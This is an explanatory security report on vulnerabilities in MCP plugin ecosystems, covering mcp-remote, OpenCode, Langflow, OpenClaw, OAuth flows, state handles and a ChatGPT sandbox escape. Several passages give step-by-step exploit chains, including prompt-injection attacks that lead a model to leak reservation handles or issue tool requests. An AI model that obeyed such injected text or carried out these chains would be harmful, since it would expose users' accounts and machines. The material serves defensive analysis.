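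The download figure is a poor guide to the number of people at risk. Patch Day Alert notes that automated build systems and mirrors inflate such counts. More fundamentally, an application is vulnerable to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command. An application that always starts the same program from a fixed entry adds to the downloads without being vulnerable. OX's most concrete number is much smaller. Using Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, it found 915 servers running Langflow, a product whose settings a stranger could change.

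### Whether the fault lies in MCP

OX asked Anthropic to change the developer kits so that every application built on them would be protected. Anthropic declined and, by OX's account, answered that the behaviour was expected, that the way MCP starts local programs is a secure default, and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it. LangChain took the same view of its own MCP library. Makers of coding tools argued that users must decide which projects to trust. Patch Day Alert reports that Anthropic made one concession about a week after OX's private disclosure, adding a note to its security documentation that STDIO connections "should be used with caution".

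The most detailed defence of this position came from outside Anthropic, in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026). Hirschberg, the chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepted that the individual flaws were real but disputed their common cause. He argued that developers' tools are full of configuration files that contain commands. Jupyter, a notebook program popular with data scientists, has started programs from such files since about 2015. During installation, the package manager npm runs commands that the package's author supplied. Some code editors run a command from a project's container settings as soon as the developer opens the folder.

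Hirschberg used Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, to show what he would count as a vulnerability. Git runs scripts from a folder called "hooks", and nobody considers that a vulnerability. In 2024, however, researchers found that a hostile project could place its own script in that folder while a developer was copying the project. This was a vulnerability (CVE-2024-32002) because it let a stranger's input reach a folder that only the owner should control.

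Hirschberg compared tools by how well they check with the user before running a command. He put MCP in the middle of the range because Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server and require a restart. He ranked direnv, which loads a project's settings into the developer's command line, the highest. It records a fingerprint of the approved file and asks for approval again after any edit, a method he suggested MCP adopt. He also granted that AI assistants have made this whole class of files more dangerous. Older tools rely on a person reviewing a file before anything runs it, but an assistant under prompt injection can write the file itself.

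Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, answered the "by design" defence without naming Hirschberg. He told TechTalks that MCP could block arbitrary commands by default and still be flexible. Developers who needed such commands would set an option whose name made the danger plain. OX also argued that many people now build AI applications with little security training and have AI write much of the code, so leaving the checks to them guarantees mistakes.

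Anthropic and Hirschberg are right that most of the bugs were in the applications. The developer kit receives a command as text and has no way to check whether the application's programmer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a form. Only the application has that information. Letta and DocsGPT could fix their services without any change to MCP.

Hirschberg's comparison fits a developer installing a package on her own laptop better than it fits a hosted service, though, where a stranger can use an open settings page to choose what runs on somebody else's machine. His middling grade for MCP also depends on approvals and restarts, neither of which Windsurf required.

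OX has the stronger case on the value of safer defaults. Besides its own findings, it lists five flaws of the same type that other researchers had reported separately, in MCP Inspector, LibreChat, WeKnora, Cursor and a small package for creating MCP servers. So many programmers misused the same function in the same way that a warning built into it would probably have stopped some of them.

But OX overstated what its remedy would do. It proposed that the kits either run only complete commands from a fixed list or permit only certain programs, and it claimed that this would protect every downstream project at once. Its own bypass of Flowise shows why a list of permitted programs is not enough. A fixed list of complete commands would be much harder to defeat, but it would also prevent users from adding plugins of their choice, so developers of applications with open settings pages would have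 the strongest reason to turn it off.

### mcp-remote: code execution on connecting

The flaws described so far required an attacker to gain access to the platform's configuration. A flaw in mcp-remote could let an attacker take control of a user's computer even when her configuration entry was correct.

Many early MCP applications could connect only to local servers. The program mcp-remote worked around this by running on the user's computer as a local server and relaying messages to a remote one. Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face recommended it in guides to setting up remote plugins.

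In July 2025 JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, which let a hostile remote server run commands on the user's machine. The attack used the first moments of the connection:

1. The user adds the remote server's address to her configuration, and mcp-remote connects to it.
2. The server refuses the connection and asks for a login.
3. mcp-remote asks the server for the address of its sign-in page, and the server returns an address that contains a concealed command.
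4. mcp-remote hands the address to a software package called "open", which opens web pages in the user's browser. On Windows, the package does this by inserting the address into an instruction for PowerShell, the Windows command shell.
5. PowerShell treats part of the address as a command and runs it.

The program did not check that the server had supplied an ordinary web address. The mistake resembles prompt injection, but it could be fixed completely because software can mark exactly where an address begins and ends. Glen Maddern, who maintains mcp-remote, promptly released the fix in version 0.1.16. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 remain vulnerable.

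JFrog gained full control over the command on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it could start programs but had only limited influence over what they did, though it thought further research might achieve more. The attack could also work against a user of a legitimate server if the connection was unencrypted, because an attacker on the same network could intercept the traffic and supply the address instead. JFrog considered this likely inside offices, where people tend to trust local servers and skip encryption.

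JFrog described its finding as the first full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario" on a computer connecting to an untrusted MCP server. The phrase refers to realistic conditions, not to an actual attack. JFrog demonstrated the flaw by opening the calculator on a test machine. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed exploitation as "none" on the day of publication.

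The flaw removed a remote plugin's main safety advantage, which is that it normally starts with access only to the data the platform sends it. If the travel company's server had been hostile, its operator would have been running programs on the user's laptop before she asked about Lisbon. No approval setting in the assistant would have helped, because the attack would have been over before the model could propose an action for her to approve.

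Other programs handled the sign-in address in similar ways, so updating mcp-remote did not end the problem. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (September 2025) reported that a malicious server could take control of a user's computer through Claude Code or Gemini CLI, and demonstrated this by opening a calculator through Claude Code. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains why the mistake recurs. Any desktop or command-line application that supports OAuth has to open a browser at an address the server chooses. Some programming languages include a safe function for this, but developers often use a third-party package without knowing how it passes the address on.

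### OpenCode: code execution at sign-in

OpenCode is an open-source coding assistant made by the company Anomaly. On October 19, 2026, 15 months after the mcp-remote flaw, the security company Pillar Security disclosed that OpenCode had almost the same flaw. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), OpenCode used the same "open" package. A user had reported the package's behaviour on Windows as a risk in 2023, and version 11 of the package fixed it, but OpenCode was still using an older release.

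The attack on OpenCode required slightly more help from the developer than the one on mcp-remote. The command ran only when the developer started signing in to the hostile server and OpenCode tried to open the browser. Adding the server to OpenCode or starting a session with it was not enough. The flaw affected Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. It did not affect macOS or ordinary Linux, where OpenCode opened the browser without a command shell.

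Pillar proposed a severity of 9.8 out of 10. That looks high, since JFrog gave the flaw in mcp-remote a 9.6 even though exploiting it required less action from the user. The consequences were equally serious, because the attacker's code would run with all the developer's access.

Accepting only addresses that begin with "http" or "https" does not prevent the attack. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports Pillar's explanation that an attacker can hide the command inside an otherwise normal https address. OpenCode added the check, but the newer version of the package fixed the flaw by quoting the address so that PowerShell reads it only as text. Pillar advised developers to avoid the shell and pass the address to the browser as a separate argument.

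Anomaly released the fix on September 28 in version 1.18.33, a month after Pillar's private report. It described the change as a cleanup of the code that launches the browser, and it published no advisory and requested no CVE identifier. Companies' scanners rely on those identifiers to find outdated software, so they will not flag the vulnerable versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Anomaly has published advisories for other flaws in OpenCode that allowed code execution. It treated this one differently because it considers a malicious MCP server outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product is supposed to withstand. Its security policy puts the servers that a user configures "outside our trust boundary".

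Microsoft made a similar argument about tool descriptions, which a model has to read. The argument is weaker here because OpenCode had no need to let a remote server write part of a PowerShell command. A developer who adds a server agrees to send it requests, not to run its programs. The developer may also have been right to trust the server when adding it. The Hacker News observed that an attacker could later take over a legitimate server, or acquire its web address after the owner let it lapse.

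### Langflow: administrator rights for strangers

In the mcp-remote and OpenCode cases, the attacker operated a plugin. Attackers could exploit the Langflow flaws of October 2026 without a hostile plugin, through the platform's own MCP interface.

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, called flows. It can also act as an MCP server, offering those flows as tools to other AI applications. On October 28, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin on two flaws that anyone on the network could exploit without an account. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), CVE-2026-93680 let an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 let an attacker run code. IBM scored both at 9.8.

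Langflow has an automatic login, meant for developers working alone on their own machines, that makes every visitor an administrator without a password. According to its description in the code, the setting "should only be used in development environments", but it was on by default. An operator who put Langflow on a public server without turning it off gave every visitor administrator rights.

Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, reconstructs how an attacker could combine the two flaws:

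1. The attacker requests a session from the automatic login and receives an administrator's tokens.
2. With those tokens, the attacker connects to Langflow's MCP interface and lists its tools, which include tools for writing and running flows.
3. The attacker creates a flow that contains a custom component, which in Langflow is a piece of Python code.
4. Langflow runs the flow, and with it the attacker's code, on the server.

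This is Trent's reading, and it goes further than IBM's brief description. IBM called the code-execution flaw "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration", meaning the listing of tools in the second step. A module in Metasploit, a public collection of tools for testing and attacking systems, performs the first half of the sequence. It connects to the MCP interface without credentials and lists the tools, but runs no code. Its author tested it with automatic login turned on. IBM did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off were also vulnerable.

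The flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0, which turns automatic login off by default, fixes them. IBM offered no workaround for operators who could not upgrade. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, advised anyone whose server had been open to the internet to assume that someone had taken the model and database keys stored on it, and to replace them.

IBM had been repairing Langflow's automatic login for months. OX Security reported in January 2026 that a stranger could obtain a Langflow session and use it to add a local plugin with any command. In July IBM disclosed another flaw in the automatic login, which gave any caller long-lasting administrator tokens. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) recommends version 1.10.1 as the fix. According to Trent, the earlier fixes shortened the life of the tokens but still let anonymous visitors obtain them. IBM called one of the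 October flaws "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control".

The open login also made other bugs far more dangerous. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes a component that was supposed to restrict Python code to approved functions but did not. With automatic login on, anyone could exploit this flaw, not only people with accounts. Turning automatic login off did not fully fix the problem, because IBM also found a default administrator password in the code, which Langflow restored at every start even if the operator had set a different one.

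Langflow's code for starting local plugins also had weaknesses. The launcher blocked certain environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from whatever started it, because they can make a command shell run extra code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) records that the blocklist omitted three. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* covers further gaps in how Langflow checked plugin commands and configuration. Like the Flowise bypass, these cases show how hard it is to secure a launcher by listing what it must refuse.

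The Hacker News checked the October 30 update of the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and did not find the October flaws there. The catalogue did list six earlier Langflow flaws, and criminals had used at least one of them for ransomware. Langflow is the orchestration layer for the flows it runs, so an attacker who gained administrator control could rewrite the instructions a model receives or replace the answer it returns. If a travel company had built its customer assistant on Langflow, the attacker could change what the assistant told every customer without altering the model.

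### How common code flaws are in plugins

Plugins contain flaws of their own. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) summarises an October 2026 study by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Université Montpellier and Dartmouth College. They tested 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools and verified 253 vulnerabilities. These affected 343 tools (about 10%) on 118 servers (about 43%).

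The researchers used fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs to find faults. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, so it would miss most of the relevant flaws. For example, a plugin whose description says it only accesses one folder could return a file from another without crashing. The researchers' program, ToFu, therefore checks each tool against its own description. A language model reads the description, picks suitable checks from a set of 74 and suggests inputs to start from. Conventional code, rather than the model, decides whether a tool has failed. It monitors which files, programs and network addresses the tool accesses or, if it can't see inside the tool, checks whether the tool rejects forbidden requests.

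Some of the flaws let a caller read files outside the permitted folder or get around restrictions on commands, while others only let a caller insert false lines into a log. The 43% is therefore the share of servers with at least one flaw of any severity, and the share that would let an attacker run programs must be lower. The researchers tested the tools themselves and did not establish that an attacker could exploit each one as users had installed it.

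Hasty development may be part of the cause. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a study of about 19,000 MCP server repositories, estimated that at least 20% contained code written with AI help. Trend Micro called this estimate conservative and based it on signs such as unused imports, which appeared in half of the repositories.

### Why a flawed plugin is not yet a captured platform

To exploit a flaw in a plugin, an attacker must get a request to it. Some MCP servers accept requests from anyone on the internet. Most local ones do not, so the attacker has to get the model to send the request. Suppose a flaw in the user's file-store plugin lets requests open files outside her travel folder. The attacker might send her an email with instructions that lead the model to request one of those files.

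The ToFu researchers showed that a tool can run without the model deciding to use it. In their "Repeat-After-Me" attack, they told the model to repeat a passage containing a tool request. When it did, the orchestration layer treated the repeated text as a genuine request and carried it out. The attack worked in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen. A plugin's inputs are therefore not necessarily safe just because they came from the model in the correct format.

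What the attacker gains then depends on where the plugin runs. A flaw in a remote plugin exposes the developer's server, which gives the attacker the same access as a dishonest developer. The attacker can also reach users' machines if the client has a flaw like the one in mcp-remote.

A flaw in a local plugin can give an attacker more direct access to the platform. If the flaw lets the attacker run commands and no sandbox confines the plugin, that is enough to take over the platform. A flaw that only lets the attacker read files may still expose an access token. If the attacker can also write files, the most useful target may be the platform's plugin configuration, because the platform will run a command added there the next time it starts.

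## Flaws in logins, access tokens and forwarded requests

An attacker with the right access token does not need to run a program on the user's computer or mislead a model. A mistake in how a platform or plugin obtains, stores or checks tokens can therefore give an attacker all the access those tokens grant.

### How a platform gets permission to act for the user

Suppose the user connects the mailbox plugin from the running example. In the usual OAuth login, five things happen:

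1. The platform opens the mail provider's sign-in page in her browser. The link identifies the application that wants access, lists the permissions it wants, and gives a redirect address, where the provider should send her afterwards.
2. She signs in and approves the request.
3. The provider sends her browser to the redirect address with an authorization code, a short-lived string that stands for her approval.
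4. The platform exchanges the code for an access token and stores it.
5. The platform attaches the token to later requests.

Some remote MCP servers connect the platform to another service, such as a mail provider, and this involves two tokens. The plugin obtains one from the mail provider and keeps it. It issues the other to the platform, which presents it whenever it calls the plugin.

Three checks keep this arrangement safe. First, when the browser returns from the sign-in page, the platform should confirm that the same person began the login. It can store a random value in the user's browser beforehand and compare it with the value that comes back. Without this check, an attacker can begin a login and trick the user into finishing it.

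A service that receives a token should also check that the token was issued for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance forbids MCP servers to accept tokens that were not issued for them or to pass them on to another service. A plugin that passes them on can bypass the other service's usage limits, and that service's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong party.

The last check is on who is making each call. The mailbox plugin's token works for anyone who can get the plugin to use it.

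### Logins that someone else began

In June 2023, researchers at Salt Labs, part of Salt Security, found three kinds of login flaw in ChatGPT plugins. They published their findings in 2024.

One flaw was in ChatGPT itself. According to a Hacker News article reposted by Vulners, ChatGPT did not check that the user had started a plugin's installation, so an attacker could trick the user into installing any plugin the attacker chose. SecurityWeek reported that the plugin would then have received the user's messages, including any passwords in them. The attacker could also have tried prompt injection through the plugin's description.

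Another flaw was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins. It did not properly verify who was requesting an authorization code, so an attacker could submit another user's ID and receive a code that represented that user. Salt Labs demonstrated this on AskTheCode, a plugin that answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories. SC Media noted that the victim did not have to click anything. The attacker would have gained whatever GitHub access the victim had given the plugin, including access to any private code.

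The remaining flaw was that several plugins did not check the redirect address. An attacker could send the user a link with a different address, and the plugin would deliver her credentials there. The researchers demonstrated this on Charts, a plugin by Kesem AI.

PluginLab and Kesem AI fixed their flaws, according to TechTarget. BetaNews' *Flaws in ChatGPT extensions allowed access to sensitive data* reported that all the issues were fixed quickly. Salt Labs saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

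MCP plugins can make a similar mistake. A mailbox plugin may use one fixed identity with the mail provider, whichever platform is calling, while allowing any application to register with the plugin itself. After the user approves the plugin once, the mail provider may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the approval page next time. Model Context Protocol's guidance describes how an attacker can combine these conditions:

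1. The attacker registers an application with the plugin and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for that application.
3. The mail provider finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
4. The plugin sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token.

The attacker can now use the plugin to read the user's mail. The mail provider cannot distinguish this login from a legitimate one, because both appear to come from the plugin she approved. The plugin therefore has to show its own approval page, naming the application requesting access, before it sends her to the provider.

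### The OpenClaw gateway flaw

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source personal assistant that can run on the user's computer, with access to that computer and her messaging apps. The user manages its orchestration layer, called the gateway, through a web page called the Control UI, which stores an access token for the gateway.

In early February 2026 the project disclosed CVE-2026-25253. The advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), explains that the Control UI accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the stored token. An attacker could therefore create a link that named their own server as the gateway, and the page would send them the token of any user who clicked it.

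The token alone was of limited use against most users because their gateways accepted connections only from the same computer. depthfirst, one of the two parties that reported the bug, describes how a second flaw removed this obstacle in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. For WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections, the receiving program has to check which site is connecting, and OpenClaw's gateway did not. A hostile web page could therefore use the visitor's browser to reach the gateway on her computer and log in with the stolen token.

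OpenClaw had safeguards in case the assistant was misled. By default, it asked users before running dangerous commands, and users could also confine commands to a sandboxed container. However, anyone with the token could change both settings. In depthfirst's demonstration, the attacking page turned off the prompts, moved commands out of the container and ran a harmless command on the user's computer within milliseconds of the visit.

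The attacker could take over the platform on one machine, and so read the user's messages, act through her accounts and reconfigure the assistant.

The flaw could be exploited through a web link, not a plugin. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the leak by asking the user to confirm any new gateway address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists all earlier versions as vulnerable, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed exploitation as "poc" on February 3, meaning that a proof of concept existed.

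### Predictable session numbers in oatpp-mcp

An attacker can also interfere with a user's connection to an honest plugin. Before July 2026, an MCP server could give each client a session number and use it to match messages to clients. In one connection method, now deprecated, the client kept a channel open for replies and sent its requests separately, labelled with the session number. The server sent each reply to the channel with the same number. Anyone who knew a user's number could therefore submit a request, and the server would deliver the reply to that user's assistant.

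MCP's rules called for session numbers that nobody could guess. JFrog's *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025) disclosed that oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to the C++ web framework Oat++, used the memory address of each session's data as its session number (CVE-2025-6515). These numbers were much more predictable, because programs often reuse memory addresses once they become free. An attacker could open and close many sessions, record their numbers and wait for the server to assign one of them to a real user.

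Most clients protect themselves by accepting only replies with an expected event number, but they often count up from a low number. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains that an attacker could send many messages with low numbers until the client accepted one.

To demonstrate the attack, JFrog connected a Claude client to a test server that suggested Python packages. The user asked for an image-processing package. Meanwhile, the attacker sent requests under the same session number, which caused the server to return the name of a different package. Claude showed the user the attacker's package and dropped the real reply. If the user had installed the attacker's package, she would have run the attacker's code.

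JFrog called this technique "prompt hijacking", although in the demonstration the attacker replaced a plugin's answer rather than the user's prompt. The replacement answer gave a false package name and contained no instruction that the model could have rejected.

The attack required network access to a server that used the older connection method. JFrog rated the flaw's severity as medium (6.8) and listed no mitigation. CISA recorded no exploitation on the day of publication, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025).

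### What changed when MCP dropped sessions

The July 2026 version of MCP removed session numbers, mostly for practical reasons. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, pointed out that applications had never shared a definition of a session. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications at launch, and web applications typically on each page load, so a plugin's developer could not predict how long a session would last or whether several conversations would share it.

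The change also ended one kind of attack when the client and server both use the new version, because there is no protocol session number to steal or guess. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri identify a second benefit in *The New MCP Specification*. Previously, servers could send requests to the client at any time, so a compromised plugin could interrupt the user with a prompt of its own. Now a plugin can ask for input only in reply to a request from the client.

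Software that uses an older version of the protocol still has that version's risks. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives developers a year to move away from the connection method that oatpp-mcp used. Anthropic was still rolling out support for the new version across its products on the day of release.

Plugins still need a way to keep information between requests. If the user asks the assistant to hold a seat on the Lisbon flight while she checks her calendar, the travel plugin now returns a state handle, which is an identifier for the reservation. The model includes the handle in its next call, and the plugin uses it to look up the reservation.

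The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text. It appears in the conversation, and from there it can end up in chat logs, text the user copies, and instructions one AI agent writes for another. If the plugin lets anyone who presents the handle change the reservation, the handle works as a credential, and an attacker who obtains or guesses it can view or change the reservation without logging in as the user.

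Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker can use prompt injection to read a handle from the conversation or insert one. For example, an instruction hidden in a hotel review might make the model send the handle of the user's reservation to the attacker. The review might instead contain the handle of the attacker's own reservation. If the model used that handle by mistake, it could add the user's passport details to a booking that the attacker can read.

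Both attacks fail if the plugin checks that the handle belongs to the account making the request. Alexander compares a handle to the identifier of a Google document, which appears in web addresses and browser histories. Knowing the identifier is not enough to open the document, because Google also checks the reader's account. The Model Context Protocol's guidance likewise requires plugins that have logins to verify every request, and forbids them from treating a handle as proof of identity.

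Plugins without logins have no account to check. For these plugins, Alexander recommends random handles with a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of entropy, enough to make them practically impossible to guess. Neither measure prevents injected text from making the model reveal a handle, but a short lifetime gives the attacker less time to use it.

Kale's title therefore overstates how much the new version changed. GitHub, Linear, Notion and Stripe already offered plugins that returned identifiers and accepted them in later calls. But the new version does expose some information that used to be hidden. Session numbers used to travel in message headers that the model never saw, so injected text could not easily make the model repeat them. Jaiswal presents the visibility of handles as an advantage, because the model can reason about them and pass them between tools, but it also exposes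 them to prompt injection.

Security now depends more on each plugin's developer. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that a handle with unlimited power would only move the risk from one layer to another. Some plugins also give the client a record of an unfinished task to send back later, and an attacker might alter it first. Zavodchik and colleagues note that MCP includes an instruction for developers to verify these records but no method for doing so.

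### Plugins that do not check who is calling

Many plugins log in to another service once and then use the stored access token for every request. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied plugins that do this without distinguishing between callers, a flaw they call *caller identity confusion*. After the legitimate user has logged in, an attacker who can reach the plugin can send it a request, and the plugin will carry it out with the user's access, without the attacker ever seeing the token.

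The researchers collected 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from two public datasets. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, analysed each one in three stages. It found the code that runs when a client calls a tool. It then followed that code to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and looked for a check on the caller along the way. If the code contained a login whose effect was unclear, the program ran the tool and recorded whether the call succeeded.

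They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. The table shows the three types of weakness. Some servers had more than one, so the counts add up to more than 2,846.

| Weakness | What the server did | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Ran the tool for any caller | 1,279 |
| Stored login | Checked once, then reused the result for later calls | 242 |
| Incomplete check | Checked while running, but inconsistently or against shared data | 1,639 |

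The true rate may be somewhat higher than 46.4%, because the percentages in the study's breakdown imply that it covers only about 5,400 servers, and 2,846 is about 53% of those. The program also missed just under 10% of the authorization checks in a sample of 100 projects that the researchers examined by hand, and its false positive rate was between 4% and 5%.

Popular servers were often insecure. Only about 35% of those with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, were secure, though the breakdown included just 66 such servers.

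An insecure server is not necessarily open to attack. The researchers assumed that the attacker could send it requests over a network, but most local plugins do not accept such requests. They tested the code only on their own machines. A smaller review of 87 popular open-source MCP projects gives a better idea of the serious cases. In eight of the projects, they found login flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

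In one of their examples, a plugin logged in to Slack with a powerful token when it started, then posted and read messages for anyone who called it. Slack would receive a valid token whether a request came from the user or an attacker, so it could not tell them apart. Other plugins let any caller move the mouse, type on the keyboard and take screenshots.

Huang and colleagues blame the plugins, not MCP, because the protocol allows a server to reuse a login without specifying who may benefit from it. They propose that servers tie each login to a session created during MCP's opening handshake. The July 2026 version of MCP removed both the handshake and the session, so developers who adopt that version need to verify the caller on every request instead.

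In the new version, each request carries a description of the client, and the client can add further fields, such as the name of the customer it works for. The protocol does not verify these fields. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that if a server used them to decide permissions, an attacker could claim to be an administrator.

### How many plugins are open to the internet

Caller checks matter most for plugins that strangers can reach. Censys, a company that scans the internet, began looking for MCP servers on April 24, 2026. By April 28 it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses, according to its report *MCP Servers on the Internet*. By May 6 it had found more than 21,000, partly because the scan was still in progress. All the services it counted returned a description of themselves without requiring a login, and 11,379 offered at least one tool.

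Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools. It found 1,056 that appeared to offer database access and 687 that appeared to control the computer they ran on. About 90 had tools with names such as "run_command". One service, apparently on someone's personal laptop, offered a full command shell and clipboard access.

Censys did not run any of these tools, so the count of visible services may include some that an attacker could not use. Some may have been test versions with no real system behind them, and others may have required a token to run a tool. At least one was probably a decoy, since it was labeled as a company's production server and advertised what looked like passwords and keys, but none appeared to be real.

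Bitsight's earlier count, from December 2025, was far lower, at about 1,000 MCP servers without access controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The companies used different scanners and definitions, so comparing the two figures does not give a growth rate. Huang and colleagues' 46.4% also can't be applied to Censys's count, because their sample came from published code and most of the servers in it may never have been online.

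Attackers are also searching for MCP servers. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors hostile traffic, reported scanners that send MCP's opening message to large numbers of machines and look for servers that answer. If a scanner finds a plugin that holds a user's login and does not check its callers, the scanner's operator can use that user's account without stealing anything first, as with Langflow's default login.

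### Making a server forward a request

In server-side request forgery, the attacker exploits a server's network access rather than a user's account. If the travel plugin can fetch a hotel's web page from an address that the model supplies, an attacker could have it fetch an address inside the travel company's network. The machine at that address would refuse a connection from the internet but might accept one from the plugin, which would then return the contents to the attacker.

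Google, JPMorgan and others have fixed a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in their MCP servers, which are plugins rather than LLM platforms. Such a flaw endangers the network where the plugin runs.

A hostile plugin can also try to turn the platform itself into the forwarder. During login, the MCP client asks the plugin where to find its sign-in service and then fetches the addresses it receives. The mcp-remote flaw used one such address to run a command. Model Context Protocol's guidance describes an attack that does not need any command:

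1. The platform connects to the hostile plugin, which asks for a login.
2. The plugin supplies an address inside the platform's own network as the place to find login details.
3. The platform fetches the address.
4. Part of the response reaches the plugin in an error message or a later request.

The most valuable target is often the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where programs on a rented server can get information about that server, including temporary credentials. If a commercial platform fetched those credentials and leaked them, the attacker might gain access to systems that serve many customers. The extent of that access would depend on the permissions the company had given the server.

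The guidance advises platforms to refuse private addresses, but a simple filter is easy to evade. An attacker can write an address in an unusual format that the filter does not recognise, or supply a harmless address that redirects to an internal one. The attacker can also change where a domain name points after the platform checks it. The guidance therefore recommends sending such requests through a separate proxy that blocks internal destinations.

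OpenClaw had a related flaw in its platform code. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026), one of OpenClaw's tools accepted a gateway address without enough restrictions, so a caller could make the user's machine, which ran the assistant, try to connect to a destination the caller chose. In the earlier OpenClaw flaw, the user's browser made the connection and gave away her token.

Sign-in services face the same problem. The July 2026 version of MCP favours a new way for applications to identify themselves. The application supplies a web address, and the sign-in service fetches a description of the application from it. A hostile application could supply an internal address. The service has to fetch the description before it can determine whether to trust the application, so it needs the same protections against internal addresses as the platform does.

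## Flaws in how the chat window displays plugin content

An attacker whose script runs inside the chat window does not need to steal a token, because the user is already logged in. Chat windows now display interactive pages from plugins and the model, and these pages contain code that the platform's developers did not write. The platform has to run that code without letting it reach the rest of the window.

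### Why chat windows run code from plugins and models

Text is a poor format for some results. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing its standard for plugin pages, gives the example of a database query that returns hundreds of rows. The model can summarise them, but a user who wants to sort the rows by revenue or see only last week's has to type a new request each time. Choosing a flight seat through the travel plugin in the running example is similarly awkward in text. If the plugin can show a seat map inside the conversation, the user can click the seat she wants.

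ChatGPT can also answer a request with HTML, the language of web pages, and its Preview feature turns that HTML into a small working page.

Plugin pages began with an independent project called MCP-UI. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the idea struggled to win support at an early summit, and four days later OpenAI released a kit for building interactive ChatGPT apps. OpenAI, Anthropic and the creators of MCP-UI then wrote a common standard, MCP Apps, which was proposed in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's code editor VS Code all support it. MCP Apps became MCP's first official extension in January 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it also shipped with the protocol's July 2026 version.

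### How a browser contains an untrusted page

Browsers tell sites apart by their origin, roughly the first part of a web address, such as https://chatgpt.com. A script from one origin cannot read a page from another. A platform can therefore prevent a plugin's code from reading the conversation by showing the plugin's page in a frame, a window set into the larger page, and giving that frame a different origin.

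The platform also sandboxes the frame, which turns off abilities such as opening new windows. The platform can turn individual abilities back on if the page needs them.

The page still has to exchange some information with the chat window, such as which seat the user clicked. Browsers provide a message channel for this, which Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, compares to a mail slot. Code in the frame can send messages through the channel but cannot access the chat window itself. The channel is safe only if the chat window's code checks who sent each message.

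A page can also have a content security policy, which lists where the page may load scripts from and what it may connect to. If an attacker inserts a script into the page, the browser should refuse to run it.

### The takeover of ChatGPT accounts through a shared conversation

In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs, Goyal among them, found a way past all of these barriers in ChatGPT. The attacker only had to write a conversation, publish it with ChatGPT's normal sharing feature and send someone the link. The attack then worked as follows:

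1. A logged-in user opens the shared conversation, which contains an interactive graph and a block of HTML.
2. To draw the graph, ChatGPT loads a mathematics library called MathLive into the main page. MathLive starts listening for messages about its on-screen keyboard.
3. ChatGPT runs the HTML as a Preview, in a sandboxed frame with its own origin. Code in the Preview sends MathLive a new keyboard layout.
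4. MathLive accepts the layout without checking who sent it, and inserts the HTML inside it into the main page.
5. That HTML creates another frame. The new frame has no sandbox, and the browser treats it as part of chatgpt.com.
6. ChatGPT's content security policy blocks code written directly into the new frame but allows scripts from YouTube. The researchers got a YouTube service to return a response containing their own code, and the browser ran it.

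The graph, the Preview and the sharing feature were each harmless on their own. The Preview's code stayed inside its sandboxed frame but made trusted code in the main page act for it, much as injected text makes an assistant use a mailbox that the attacker cannot open.

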